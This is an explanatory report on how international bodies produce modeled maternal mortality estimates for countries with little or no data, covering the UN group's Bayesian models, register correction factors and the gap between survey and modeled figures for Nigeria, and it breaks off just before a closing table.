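# Modeled Estimates Used as Measured Data: Global Health Figures and AI-Generated Statistics

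## Measured figures, modeled estimates and the gaps between them

Many of the health statistics that governments, aid donors and newspapers use are modeled estimates, meaning values that a statistical model produces by adjusting, combining or replacing observations. Statisticians calculate a measured figure from observations of the population it describes, such as a register or a survey, and it can still be wrong. A country that records every birth and death can calculate a death rate directly from those records. Most poor countries keep no complete record, so international bodies publish modeled estimates for them. A data gap is a place, period or group without any usable observations. Statisticians have filled data gaps with models for decades. Machine-learning systems now fill them too, and language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and produce text, including numbers,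 do so less formally.

On the printed page a measured figure and a modeled estimate look alike. The World Health Organization (WHO) and four other international bodies, which together form the UN maternal mortality group, publish maternal death rates for 195 countries and territories. WHO (2025) gives these two regional values for 2023 in *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023*:

| Region | Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 80% uncertainty interval |
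|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Rest of Oceania | 173 | 116 to 268 |

The middle column gives the maternal mortality ratio. A death counts as maternal if a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. Accidents don't count. The uncertainty interval is the range around the model's estimate that has a stated probability, here 80%, of containing the true value.

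The figure of 3 is based on 69 country-years of register data out of a possible 78 since 1985, plus 53 country-years of special investigations. The figure of 173, which covers a dozen or so island countries over the same period, is based on 19 country-years from registers, seven from household surveys, one from a census and 41 from miscellaneous sources. Most country-years have no data. *A Bayesian approach to the global estimation of maternal mortality* (Alkema, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) notes that Papua New Guinea, by far the most populous of these countries, had no observations in the group's 2014 database. Both figures came from the same model, but the model follows the data closely where the data are good, so the 3 is close to a count, while the 173 relies heavily on prediction.

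### How deaths and their causes enter the record

Vital registration is the official recording of births, deaths and causes of death. When it works, a doctor certifies the cause of each death, a coder translates the certificate into the categories of WHO's International Classification of Diseases, and the country sends WHO its yearly totals by age, sex and cause.

Where there is no working death register, interviewers for household surveys such as the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the main source of health data in many poor countries, ask people about relatives, typically sisters, who died between the ages of 15 and 49, and whether each was pregnant or had recently given birth. Some censuses include a similar question. Neither source establishes the cause of death, so the total includes women who died of unrelated illnesses while pregnant. The UN group corrects for this by assuming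 that 10% of such deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, and 15% in other low- and middle-income countries, were unrelated to the pregnancy. It calls these historical assumptions and plans to re-examine the evidence for them.

India goes further with its Sample Registration System, which records births and deaths in a representative sample of households. It determines causes of death by verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks the dead person's family about symptoms and physicians or software then assign a cause. The error rate of these assignments matters a good deal for malaria, which is discussed later.

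Even a death register can undercount maternal deaths, because some deaths go unregistered and others are recorded with the wrong cause. When Japanese researchers investigated the deaths of 2005, they found that the country's register "underreported maternal deaths by 35%", in the words of Alkema and colleagues.

People usually repeat this as "Japan's register missed 35% of maternal deaths", which probably overstates the gap. The true count may have been 35% higher than the registered one, in which case the register missed about 26% of the deaths. Specialists tend to state underreporting this way, as a percentage of the registered count. Jentoft, Nielsen and Roll-Hansen (2014), in *Adjusting maternal mortality data for international comparisons*, reviewed 72 studies of this type and converted each result into an adjustment factor, the number by which to multiply the register's count. They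 describe a factor of 1.5 as underreporting by 50%, although a register with that factor misses only a third of the deaths.

Their entry for Japan in 2005 is 1.07. It excludes suicides and other psychiatric deaths, and deaths more than 42 days after the pregnancy. On average, including the first group raises the factor by 10% and including the second raises it by 14%. (Dividing 1.35 by 1.10 and 1.14 gives 1.08, so they probably started from 1.35.) On the strict definition, the register may have missed only about 7 deaths in 100. The number of deaths a register misses therefore depends on how maternal death is defined.

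Australia's figure of 3 in the table depends on correction, as Japan's does. Jentoft and colleagues list Australian correction factors of 1.23, 1.80 and 1.97 for three successive three-year periods from 1994. Denmark's factor for 2002–2006 was 3.25. New Zealand's for 2007 was 0.85, meaning that investigators found fewer maternal deaths than the register held. The median factor was 1.5.

Official counts can miss maternal deaths for different reasons. Finnish researchers who linked death records to the abortion registry found that many abortion-related deaths had never been counted as maternal deaths. An inquiry in Kazakhstan found many misclassified deaths and suggested that health workers report less accurately when they fear the consequences.

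The size of the error is unknown for countries that have never checked. The UN group (MMEIG) now estimates that registers correctly identify 71.4% of maternal deaths, with an uncertainty interval from 22% to 97%. Even this estimate is based on fairly good registers. The group found 86 studies from 32 countries when it searched the literature for its 2019 estimates, and the evidence it uses today includes none from sub-Saharan Africa.

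### Three operations, and no sharp line

AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan (2017), in *Global estimates of country health indicators*, divide the work of turning data into estimates into three operations.

Direct calculation turns the data in a source into the quantity of interest. To get the death rate of children under five from a survey, for example, interviewers ask each woman when each of her children was born and, if a child died, at what age. The statistician then uses only conventional demographic arithmetic to work out the share who died before their fifth birthday, weighting each household by the number of households it represents.

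Adjustment corrects a known bias. For years, if a country had a good register but no study of its errors, WHO multiplied its registered maternal deaths by 1.5, so 40 deaths became 60. The extra 20 were estimated from what investigators found in other countries, rather than counted in that country.

To predict a value that nobody observed, a statistician fits a model to countries that have data, relating the quantity to covariates (variables such as national income that help predict it), and applies the model to the missing case. Drawing a line between two surveys five years apart is a simple form of prediction. Forecasting extends a country's series past its last observation. In a WHO example, a country's only source is one survey covering 2005 to 2012, so covariates determine the estimates for every later year up to 2023. Predicting for a country with no data, as the UN group had to do for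 Papua New Guinea in 2014, is called "farcasting".

This classification is useful for operations, but it doesn't sort published numbers, because a single number has often been through all three operations. AbouZahr and colleagues call such a number "an estimate with a fuzzy methodological footprint" and say that no unambiguous line separates data from estimates.

The maternal mortality ratio shows why. What a survey usually gives the UN group is the share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that were maternal. To get a ratio, the group multiplies that share by the number of such deaths in the country and divides by the number of births:

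maternal mortality ratio = share × (deaths of women aged 15–49 ÷ live births) × 100,000

Suppose a survey puts the share at 15%, and the country has 20,000 deaths of women in that age range and a million births. The ratio is 300 per 100,000 births. Only the 15% comes from the survey. The numbers of deaths and births come from the UN Population Division, which had adequate data on death rates for 120 of its 237 countries and areas. For the other 117 it used model life tables, which are standard patterns of mortality by age. So a "survey figure" for maternal mortality can include a modeled estimate even before the maternal model is applied.

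Modeled estimates also affect which register data are used, though less obviously. The UN group normally accepts a year of register data only if its usability exceeds 60%. Usability is the register's completeness multiplied by the share of deaths with a well-defined cause. Completeness is registered deaths divided by the UN Population Division's estimate of all deaths, which is modeled.

The distinction between measured and modeled figures is still useful, but it is a matter of degree that varies by country. AbouZahr and colleagues compare child death series from four countries. Canada's comes from a complete register and needs little adjustment, while Cambodia's rests on several surveys and censuses that mostly agree. Guinea-Bissau has few sources, and Nigeria has many that contradict each other.

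### Who wants the estimates, and who makes them

The most obvious reason to produce estimates is that a world total needs a value for every country. Users also want figures they can compare between countries and over time, and they want current ones, whereas a survey describes a period some years back. Independent estimates are useful because a government has a stake in its own death rate. A small team with computers can also produce numbers for the whole world for far less money than it takes to build registration offices and train the staff to run them. These are good reasons, but cheap estimates can weaken the case for paying for data.

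In its *World Health Statistics Annual*, which ran from 1957 to 1998, WHO printed the figures countries reported, set doubtful ones in italics and left a blank where it had nothing acceptable. The *World Health Statistics* that replaced it has few blanks and almost no italics. The UN Population Division had been estimating population, fertility and mortality for all countries since 1950. WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published estimates of maternal deaths in 1996. In 2006 they joined with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), the World Bank and the Population Division to form the group that now produces these estimates, whose 2025 report is the 11th in the series.

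The other main producer is the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which entered the field in 2008 and publishes the Global Burden of Disease estimates. AbouZahr, Boerma and Byass (2017), in *Bridging the data gaps*, report that the Gates Foundation had just committed another $279 million over ten years to IHME's estimation work. They compare this with Tanzania, which had to close an effective and cheap sample registration system when its main donor lost interest.

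Two producers can derive different figures from the same register. WHO applied its flat factor of 1.5, while IHME for a time derived a factor for each country from the frequency of "garbage codes", entries that could not plausibly be the underlying cause of a death. IHME's factors averaged 1.4, close to WHO's, but ranged from 1 to 5.

### How large the gaps are

For 2020 to 2022, the UN maternal mortality group had no usable data from 105 of its 195 countries, partly because it accepted registers from the pandemic years only if they were more than 95% complete. Of the 90 countries with usable data for at least one year, only nine were in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 70% of the world's maternal deaths occur.

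The pattern is the same over the longer record. Of the 1,063 country-years of data that the group holds for sub-Saharan Africa since 1985, 915 come from household surveys and 92 from registers. The observed data behind the region's maternal figures therefore come mostly from interviews.

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) were the only underlying source on maternal mortality for 24 countries in the UN estimates, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had funded the DHS program since 1984, and the program had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries. In January 2025 the US government canceled the current contract, which was worth about $237 million and due to run until 2029. According to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a UK parliamentary committee, the cancellation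 affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys in progress in 25 countries.

The DHS Program has continued since its contract was canceled. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million to ICF, the contractor that had run the surveys, to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The two grants total less than a fifth of the canceled contract's value, but Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* lists other funders, including the World Bank, UNICEF and the countries themselves. The archive of past surveys is open again, and in January 2026 The DHS Program's *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced that new surveys were under way.

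Abdel Ghany reports that, as of the end of August 2026, the Gates and Bloomberg money covered completing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Training for national statistical staff, technical support and research on survey methods had stopped. US cuts had also affected censuses and vital registration, the obvious alternatives to surveys. A UN task force reportedly plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027.

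The UN's maternal mortality estimates will still include a figure for each of the 24 countries in every round, even when no new survey has been run. The older a country's last survey interviews are, the more its figure will depend on national income, the birth rate and the share of births with a skilled attendant.

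## How a model gives a maternal death rate to a country without data

The UN maternal mortality group estimates the rate for every country, with or without data, using a statistical model called BMat ("Bayesian maternal mortality estimation"). Alkema and colleagues built the model for the group's 2015 report, and the group still uses it with some changes. In a Bayesian model, statisticians first give each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, and the data then narrow that range. A country without data has no local observations to narrow the range, so its published number comes from the starting assumptions and from what other countries' data imply.

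Susmann, Alexander and Alkema (2021), in *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations*, divide models of this kind into two parts. A process model describes how the true quantity changes over time. A data model describes the errors in each kind of source, so that the estimate can use both a flawed survey and a careful investigation without giving them equal weight.

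### From observations to shares

The group starts by collecting every eligible observation. A source must cover the whole country, and its death counts must match WHO's definition of a maternal death or be convertible to it. Governments see draft estimates before publication and can send in more data. In the 2014 database, which Alkema and colleagues used to develop BMat, 97 of 183 countries had more than five observations, 22 had one and 20 had none.

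The group then converts each observation to the share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that were maternal. It uses a share rather than a count because a share can be accurate even when some deaths are missing from the data. If a register misses half of maternal deaths and half of other deaths, its count of maternal deaths will be half the true number, but the share will still be right. If families are less likely to register a death in childbirth than other deaths, the share will be too low. When a source reports only a ratio of maternal deaths to births, the group calculates the share using UN estimates of births and of women's deaths.

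The group then corrects the data according to the type of source. From surveys that ask about deaths during pregnancy, it removes the deaths that it assumes had nothing to do with the pregnancy, 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and 15% elsewhere. It then adds 10% for deaths early in pregnancy that the survey may have missed. Together, these corrections leave the survey's share almost unchanged in sub-Saharan Africa (0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99) and lower it by about 6% elsewhere. For registers, the 2015 version used a correction factor from a special study if the country had one and 1.5 if it didn't. Special studies, which compare several sources to find maternal deaths that the register missed or mislabeled, get no correction because Alkema and colleagues assume that they miss nothing.

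Each observation also gets an error variance, and an observation with a smaller variance has more influence on the estimate. For a special study, the variance covers only the chance variation in a small number of deaths. For a survey, it also covers sampling error and an allowance for other errors in the interviews. A special study that finds 100 maternal deaths has a standard error of about 10%, while a survey without a published sampling error gets a standard error of at least 27%. The study counts about seven times as much as a survey with a standard error of 27%.

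### Predicting the share

The center of the model is a regression, an equation that the statisticians fit to the countries with data and then apply to all of them:

log(share) = a − b1·log(income) + b2·log(fertility) − b3·(skilled attendance)

The terms are as follows:

- The share is the maternal share of women's deaths, as above, but without deaths from HIV, which the group handles separately.
- Income is gross domestic product per person, adjusted for differences in prices. The group uses a five-year moving average, so a sudden boom or recession feeds through slowly.
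- Fertility is the number of births in a year per woman aged 15 to 49. A value of 0.15 means 15 births a year for every 100 women.
- Skilled attendance is the proportion of births at which a trained health worker, such as a midwife or doctor, is present.
- The coefficients b1, b2 and b3 say how strongly the share moves with each covariate. They are the same for every country in the world.
- The intercept, a, differs between countries. It raises or lowers a country's whole curve to account for whatever the three covariates leave out.

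The model uses the logarithms of income and fertility, so the effect of a change in either one depends on its percentage size. If b1 were 0.3, a 10% rise in income would lower the share by just under 3% in both Chad and Chile.

The group chose these covariates from a longer list, which included life expectancy, antenatal care and the proportion of births in health facilities. The covariates are partly modeled. According to WHO's *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025), the group fits a time-series model to surveys and routine reports to estimate skilled attendance for every year, and it fills some gaps in the income data with its own unofficial estimates. The fertility figures come from the UN Population Division's models.

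The intercept represents a country's own level of mortality in the equation. Alkema and colleagues assume that the intercepts of countries in a region vary around a regional average, and that the regional averages vary around a world average. The fewer observations a country has, the more its estimated intercept depends on the regional average and the less it depends on the country's own data.

In the simplest model of this type, the weight on a country's own data is n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of observations and k measures how noisy one observation is compared with the true differences between countries. Suppose k is 1 and the regional average would give a country a ratio of 400. If one survey gives 600, its weight is one half and the estimate is about 490, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Four surveys that all give 600 raise the estimate to about 553. With no surveys, the weight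 is zero and the estimate is 400.

Statisticians call this pull toward the region shrinkage. It is justified because a survey may have recorded only a few dozen maternal deaths, so a reading of 600 could easily be partly luck. But a country that really does differ from its neighbors will look like them until it has several observations. WHO notes that pooling also lets new data from one country slightly change the estimates for others, so Papua New Guinea's figure could change because Fiji ran a survey.

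### From a share to a ratio

The conversion from the previous section (share × women's deaths ÷ births × 100,000) turns the predicted share into a maternal mortality ratio. The numbers in the following example are invented, including the coefficients. A country has an income of $3,000 per person, a fertility of 0.15 and skilled attendance at 60% of births. Nobody there has ever measured maternal mortality. Let a be 2.296, b1 0.3, b2 1 and b3 0.5. Then

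log(share) = 2.296 − 0.3 × log(3,000) + log(0.15) − 0.5 × 0.60 = −2.303

which makes the share 0.10. If 20,000 women aged 15 to 49 died that year and there were 500,000 births, the ratio is 0.10 × 20,000 ÷ 500,000 × 100,000 = 400. That corresponds to 2,000 maternal deaths.

If income rises by 20%, to $3,600, and nothing else changes, the share falls to about 0.095 and the ratio to 379. The country's published maternal mortality improves by 5%, with roughly 100 fewer deaths, although nobody observed the deaths before or after the change. The whole improvement comes from b1, which the statisticians estimated from other countries' data.

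Skilled attendance works the same way. If it rises from 60% to 70%, with income back at $3,000, the ratio falls to 380. Fertility, however, affects both the share and the number of births. If b2 is 1, a 10% fall in fertility lowers both by 10%, so the ratio stays at 400.

The other two inputs matter just as much as the share. If the true number of women's deaths were 25,000 instead of 20,000, the ratio would rise from 400 to 500. The published uncertainty interval doesn't include uncertainty in the number of women's deaths, even where that number comes from a model.

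In countries with HIV epidemics, the group also adds maternal deaths from HIV. It estimates what proportion of the women who died of HIV were pregnant or had recently given birth, and counts 30% of the deaths among these pregnant or recently pregnant women as maternal. The estimate assumes that a pregnant woman is 0.3 times as likely to die of HIV as a woman who isn't pregnant, partly because women with HIV who become pregnant tend to be in better health. With a fertility rate of 0.15, about 5% of HIV deaths occur during or soon after pregnancy, so 1,000 HIV deaths add 15 maternal deaths. Alkema and colleagues say these values come from a mixture of published research and expert opinion.

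### How local data bend the curve

Until 2014 the group used this regression without further adjustment for most poor countries. It sorted countries into three classes. For countries with good registers, it calculated estimates directly from corrected register data. For countries with weaker data, it used the regression with an intercept specific to each country, and for countries with no data, it used the regression with the regional intercept.

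The problem was in the middle class of countries. The intercept doesn't change over time, and b1, b2 and b3 are the same everywhere, so a country's own data could move its curve up or down but couldn't change its slope. Apart from deaths from HIV, which the group added separately, the slope depended only on the covariates.

Suppose a country has two equally good surveys fifteen years apart, both showing a maternal mortality ratio of 400, but changes in its income, fertility and skilled birth attendance imply a 40% fall. The old model's closest fit was a curve with that prescribed slope running between the two points, from about 516 to about 310. The published series would therefore show a 40% fall even though the ratio was the same in both surveys.

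This mattered because one of the UN's Millennium Development Goals called for each country to cut its maternal mortality ratio by 75% between 1990 and 2015, and the group's estimates were used to measure progress. With the old model, the final assessment would have graded many poor countries on their economic growth, fertility and midwives, whatever their own surveys showed.

BMat keeps the regression but multiplies its result by a second quantity that can change every year:

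ratio in year t = expected ratio in year t × multiplier in year t

The regression gives the expected ratio, and HIV-related deaths are added separately. Alkema and colleagues set the multiplier to 1 for 1990. It drops below 1 if mortality falls faster than the covariates imply and rises above 1 if mortality falls more slowly.

The multiplier follows an ARIMA process, a standard way to describe a series whose changes persist for a while and then die away. A country's yearly rate of decline is the rate that the covariates imply plus a deviation. While the country has data, the data determine the deviation. After the last observation, the deviation shrinks toward zero, so the rate of decline moves back toward the one that the covariates imply.

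For example, suppose the covariates imply a fall of 4% a year but a country's surveys show a fall of only 2%. The deviation is −2 percentage points. If 80% of a deviation carries over from each year to the next (again an invented value), it will be −1.6 points one year after the last survey, −1.0 after three years and −0.2 after ten. The modeled rate still reflects the higher mortality that the surveys found, but by then it is falling by almost 4% a year, although nobody has observed the decline speeding up.

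### Papua New Guinea, Bolivia and El Salvador

Alkema and colleagues plot the old and new estimates for several countries side by side, and three of these countries show the range of effects that local data can have on an estimate.

Papua New Guinea had no observations, so there were no data to adjust the multiplier. The old and new estimates are similar, and both come from the three covariates, the regional intercept and a small HIV component. Even the regional intercept can't reflect conditions in Papua New Guinea, because it comes from the other countries in the region, presumably Pacific islands.

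This one estimate largely determines the regional ratio of 173 in the previous section's table. WHO's 2025 report puts Papua New Guinea's ratio for 2023 at 189, or about 480 deaths. The other island countries have fewer than 60 maternal deaths combined.

Bolivia had household surveys and census data. Its covariates implied a steady decline from 1985 onward, but the observations showed a slower one in the 1980s and 1990s. The old model could only fit a steep curve to this flatter data, so it overstated Bolivia's mortality in the 1990s. In BMat, the deviation from the rate of decline that the covariates imply is negative for those years, so the curve follows the observations. After the last study, the rate of decline gradually returns to the one the covariates imply. This may well make projections too optimistic. When Alkema and colleagues withheld recent data and tried to predict them, they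 found signs that the model overestimates recent declines in developing countries.

In El Salvador, household surveys gave much higher figures than the register. That might be because the surveys included deaths unrelated to the pregnancy, because the register mislabeled maternal deaths, or because of errors in the surveys. A special study from around 2006 found a maternal share about twice the register's. The old model gave this study the same weight as any single survey, and the model's curve missed the level the study found.

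BMat gives the study a small error variance, so the new curve passes close to it. The study also affects the estimates for other years, because the group now multiplies the register's share by at least 2.3. BMat allows for a factor as high as 3 because only 60% to 65% of deaths in El Salvador were both registered and assigned a usable cause. It seems right to trust a careful study over a survey, but if the investigators missed some deaths, the error would spread to every year of the register.

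| Country | Observations in the 2014 database | Ratio for 2023 (80% uncertainty interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | none | 189 (119 to 307) |
| Bolivia | household surveys, census | 146 (98 to 243) |
| El Salvador | register, household surveys, special study | 39 (25 to 63) |

In all three countries, the upper end of the interval is about two and a half times the lower end. A reader couldn't tell from the right-hand column alone which country had no observations.

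### What the group changed in 2019, 2023 and 2025

The regression still has the same form and the same three covariates in WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the official description of how the UN calculates the ratio. The document also specifies that predictions for countries without data use regional effects only. The revisions since 2015 mostly concern the pandemic, registers, and the UN figures used in the calculation.

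In the 2019 round the group stopped multiplying unchecked registers by 1.5. It replaced the flat factor with a second Bayesian model, BMis, which learns about registers' errors from countries where investigators have checked them. BMis estimates two quantities. Sensitivity is the proportion of true maternal deaths that the register labels as maternal. Specificity is the proportion of other deaths that it correctly labels as something else. The correction factor is

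factor = true share ÷ [sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)]

With the current sensitivity of 71.4% and no false positives, the factor is 1.4 for every unchecked register. But even a few false positives matter where maternal deaths are rare. Suppose a register wrongly labels one in 1,000 non-maternal deaths as maternal. If 10% of women's deaths are truly maternal, the factor is 1.38. If 1% are, it is 1.23. If only 0.1% are, it is 0.58, so the register overstates maternal mortality. This probably explains New Zealand's factor of 0.85 in 2007.

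For the 2023 round the group extended BMis to registers that miss some deaths altogether. By then it was also taking the number of women's deaths from the UN Population Division, whereas the 2015 model had used WHO's life tables. Changing this source changes the ratio even in a country with no maternal data, because the conversion uses the number of women's deaths.

The 2025 round dropped a rule excluding countries with 100,000 people or fewer and adopted the Population Division's 2024 figures. The main change was to calculate 2020 to 2022 separately. The group first estimates what the ratio would have been without COVID-19 by drawing a straight line between the expected values for 2019 and 2023. It then adds an estimate of maternal deaths from COVID-19.

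That second estimate needs no maternal data from the country. The group takes the number of women who died of COVID-19, estimates how many were probably pregnant or had recently given birth, and counts all of those deaths as maternal. Its central assumption is that pregnant and recently pregnant women were 1.35 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as other women. With a fertility of 0.15, 1,000 COVID-19 deaths among women of reproductive age add about 190 maternal deaths, while 1,000 HIV deaths add 15. There are reasons to treat the two diseases differently, but the evidence is limited. The COVID-19 risk, for instance, comes from an analysis of 71 observations.

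WHO reports that maternal deaths rose in 2021, "mirroring the pattern of excess deaths among women aged 15–49". In the 90 countries with usable data from the pandemic years, this match was partly observed, but in the other 105 it had to appear because the group calculated maternal deaths from excess deaths.

WHO also warns that differences between its current and earlier estimates don't represent trends over time. Each round recalculates the whole series back to 2000, so readers have to compare years within the same report to see how a country's ratio has changed.

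### Why a figure without local data can't show whether a policy worked

Postpartum bleeding is a leading cause of maternal death. The foreword to WHO's 2025 report describes a cheap drape that goes under the mother during birth and, together with recommended treatments, has reduced severe bleeding by 60%. If a country with no data on maternal mortality gave this drape to every maternity ward and maternal deaths fell by a fifth, its published ratio would be the same as without the drape, because its income, fertility and skilled attendance would be the same.

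Suppose the country trains thousands of birth attendants so badly that no lives are saved. If the attendants meet the official definition, skilled attendance still rises and the published ratio still falls. In the invented example above, a rise of ten percentage points in attendance lowered the ratio by 20 deaths per 100,000 births, regardless of what the attendants did.

The covariates are a reasonable basis for guessing a country's level of maternal mortality. Richer countries with more skilled birth attendance do have lower maternal mortality, and on average a government that expands midwifery probably saves lives. But the estimate can't show whether a particular program worked, because it assumes the average effect of attendance. An analyst who compared the country's attendance with its estimated ratio would find a neat relationship, but it would only reflect b3, the model's coefficient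 on attendance. This mistake is known as circular use.

The uncertainty interval doesn't solve the problem either. For years without data, Alkema and colleagues expect a country's true yearly rate of decline to be within about five percentage points of the rate the covariates imply. If the covariates imply a 3% decline and the true decline is 7%, the true rate is within the range the model allows. But the central estimate, which is the number people quote, still falls by about 3% a year.

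UNFPA's *Trends in Maternal Mortality 2000-2023* (2025) describes the 40% fall in global maternal mortality since 2000 as "reflecting sustained global efforts to improve access to essential health services". That may be true, and much of the fall happened in countries with data, including India, where the old covariate-based curve agreed well with the observations. But in countries without data, the estimates can't be evidence for this explanation, because the model automatically lowers them when access to skilled attendants improves.

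Some statisticians avoid covariates. Susmann and colleagues describe the UN's model for deaths of children under five, which fits a smooth curve to each country's own observations and uses no income or education data. The curve's shape depends only on those observations and on how the statisticians extend it past the last one. This approach is practical for child deaths because they are far more common than maternal deaths and ordinary household surveys record them. It could not have produced a maternal death rate for Papua New Guinea, which had no observations to fit.

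A single survey also does not settle whether a policy worked. Surveys that ask women about their sisters have to cover several years to find enough deaths. The survey in the WHO example from the previous section gives one figure for 2005 to 2012. If a program began in 2010, most of the deaths behind that figure would have happened before it started.

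## Where modeled and measured maternal mortality disagree

Nigeria has far more data on maternal deaths than Papua New Guinea does. DHS interviewers have asked Nigerian women about the deaths of their sisters in four national surveys since 2008. The UN group's estimate for Nigeria, the highest in the world, is nonetheless about 1.7 times the ratio from the latest survey.

The survey ratios below come from The DHS Program's *Saving Mothers' Lives*, a policy brief on Nigeria. The UN estimates are those WHO gives for the nearest year.

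| Survey | Survey ratio (95% interval) | UN estimate (year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 545 (354 to 736) | 1,094 (2010) |
| 2013 | 576 (500 to 652) | 1,168 (2015) |
| 2018 | 512 (407 to 618) | 1,065 (2020) |
| 2024 | 572 (444 to 699) | 993 (2023) |

The survey ratios do not differ significantly from one another, and the UN series falls by only 14% between 2000 and 2023. Both sources therefore show little progress, but they give different levels of maternal mortality.

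The UN group's 80% interval for 2023, 718 to 1,540, lies entirely above the 2024 survey's 95% interval, which ends at 699. A 95% interval for the UN estimate would be wider. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that interval would start near 600 and overlap the survey's.

The choice between the figures also affects the global total. The UN group attributes 75,000 maternal deaths to Nigeria in 2023, or 28.7% of the world's total. With the survey's ratio and the same number of births, Nigeria would have about 43,000, and the world total would drop from 260,000 to about 228,000, just below the 230,000 lower bound of the UN's global interval.

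It also matters for a claim in the foreword to WHO's report, which welcomes 2023 as the first year in which no country had a ratio over 1,000. Nigeria's estimate is 993, and WHO's guide to reading the estimates explains that the true value is as likely to be above the central estimate as below it. For Chad, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Somalia, the upper end of the interval is above 1,000, so each has a more than 10% chance of exceeding it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five countries are below 1,000 is at most about one in three (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.33). If the 2024 survey is right, however, Nigeria was far below 1,000.

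The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's (IHME) figure for Nigeria is much closer to the survey's. The press release on its latest estimates, *Global maternal deaths fell to 240,000 in 2023* (2026), gives no ratio for Nigeria but lists the ten countries with the highest ratios. Nigeria is not among them, so its ratio can't be higher than the lowest on the list, Gabon's 586. IHME still estimates that Nigeria has the most maternal deaths of any country, because it has so many births.

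### How many Nigerian women die of anything

Dividing a maternal mortality ratio by the maternal share of women's deaths shows how many women's deaths per 100,000 births the ratio implies.

| | Ratio | Maternal share of women's deaths | Implied women's deaths per 100,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN group, 2023 | 993 | 20.1% | about 4,940 |
| 2024 survey | 572 | 28% | about 2,040 |

The 28% comes from a verbal autopsy study that followed up the 2024 survey. It may not cover exactly the same deaths as the 572, so the division is rough. But the UN group's figures imply about 2.4 times as many women's deaths per birth as the survey's, and only a large mismatch could account for that difference.

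The survey's maternal share is higher than the UN's. Combining the survey's 28% with the UN's totals for deaths and births would give a ratio of about 1,380. So the dispute about Nigeria's maternal deaths is mostly about how many Nigerian women die of any cause.

The survey's total could easily be too low. DHS statisticians calculate the ratio from the interviews alone, dividing maternal deaths per year of the sisters' lives by births per woman per year. Women may forget a sister who died long ago or not know what happened to one who moved away. If all the sisters in a family have died, there is nobody left to interview. These omissions lower the ratio but can leave the share right, so the UN group takes only the share from a survey.

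The UN's total for women's deaths could just as easily be too high. Nigeria has no complete death register, so the UN Population Division presumably relies on a model life table. These tables often derive adult death rates from the death rate of young children, because surveys measure that better. If child mortality in Nigeria is unusually high compared with adult mortality, the table will overestimate women's deaths, and the maternal mortality ratio will be too high by the same proportion.

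The survey may well undercount women's deaths while the UN overestimates them. If the interviews miss one woman's death in three and the UN total is 60% too high, these errors would together explain the whole difference, and the true number would be about 3,060 women's deaths per 100,000 births. The maternal mortality ratio would then be about 620 using the UN's estimate of the share of deaths that are maternal, and about 860 using the survey's. A good independent count of deaths from any cause among adult women in Nigeria would help resolve the disagreement more than another estimate of the maternal share.

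### Smaller differences, and which way they push

Several other differences between the survey and the UN estimate get more attention, but they are too small to explain a gap this large, and some would widen it.

The surveys include deaths that had nothing to do with the pregnancy, which makes their ratios too high. Some recent DHS surveys ask whether a sister died from an accident or violence, but WHO still treats their results as pregnancy-related because the questions don't identify women who died of an unrelated illness. DHS surveys have also sometimes counted deaths up to two months after the pregnancy instead of 42 days, according to Ward and colleagues, whose comparison of models comes later in this section.

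Early pregnancies cause the opposite error, because a woman may not know that her sister was pregnant, particularly if the sister died after an unsafe abortion. In the verbal autopsy study, 15% of Nigerian maternal deaths followed a pregnancy with an abortive outcome, such as a miscarriage or an abortion, and survey respondents probably never report some deaths of this kind as pregnancy deaths. The UN group corrects for both errors, but in sub-Saharan Africa the two corrections almost cancel out.

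Matching the time periods makes the gap slightly larger. A DHS maternal figure usually covers the seven years before the interviews, so the 572 describes roughly 2017 to 2024. The closest UN comparison is probably the 2020 figure of 1,065.

The model's covariates could also pull the estimate away from the surveys, although the evidence here is weak. Skilled attendance in Nigeria rose from 39% of births in the 2008 survey to 46% in the 2024 survey, and the UN model's equation predicts a lower maternal mortality ratio when attendance rises. The surveys show no fall in the ratio, but this rise would probably lower the predicted ratio by only a few percent, and a survey with an interval from 444 to 699 can't detect a change that small.

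The producers also define maternal death differently. The third model in the table below, GMatH, is the one Ward and colleagues developed.

| Producer | Ages | Deaths from 42 days to a year after the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| DHS surveys | 15–49 | left out, although some surveys count up to two months |
| UN group | 15–49 | left out |
| IHME | 10–54 | included in the total and the ratio |
| GMatH | all | included in the total but not in the ratio |

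Both of IHME's choices should make its figures higher than the UN's. Yet IHME's ratio for Nigeria is at least 40% lower than the UN's, so the gap would be larger if both used the same definitions.

The age range has a bigger effect on the maternal share. IHME attributes 5.5% of deaths among women aged 10 to 54 to maternal causes, while the UN group attributes 8.9% among women aged 15 to 49. Much of the difference arises because many women die in their early fifties and very few of those deaths are maternal. Comparing the two percentages directly makes the producers seem to disagree much more than they do.

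### Close totals, distant countries

The two producers' global estimates are close. The UN group estimates 260,000 maternal deaths in 2023, or 197 per 100,000 live births, and IHME estimates 240,000, or 191 per 100,000. These figures imply about 132 million births for the UN group and about 126 million for IHME.

The agreement is recent. In its previous edition, IHME estimated about a third fewer maternal deaths worldwide for 2020 than the UN group did. Since then, IHME has added more than 1,000 data sources and changed its methods.

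The agreement also disappears at the level of countries. This table has all ten countries from IHME's list, with Nigeria added.

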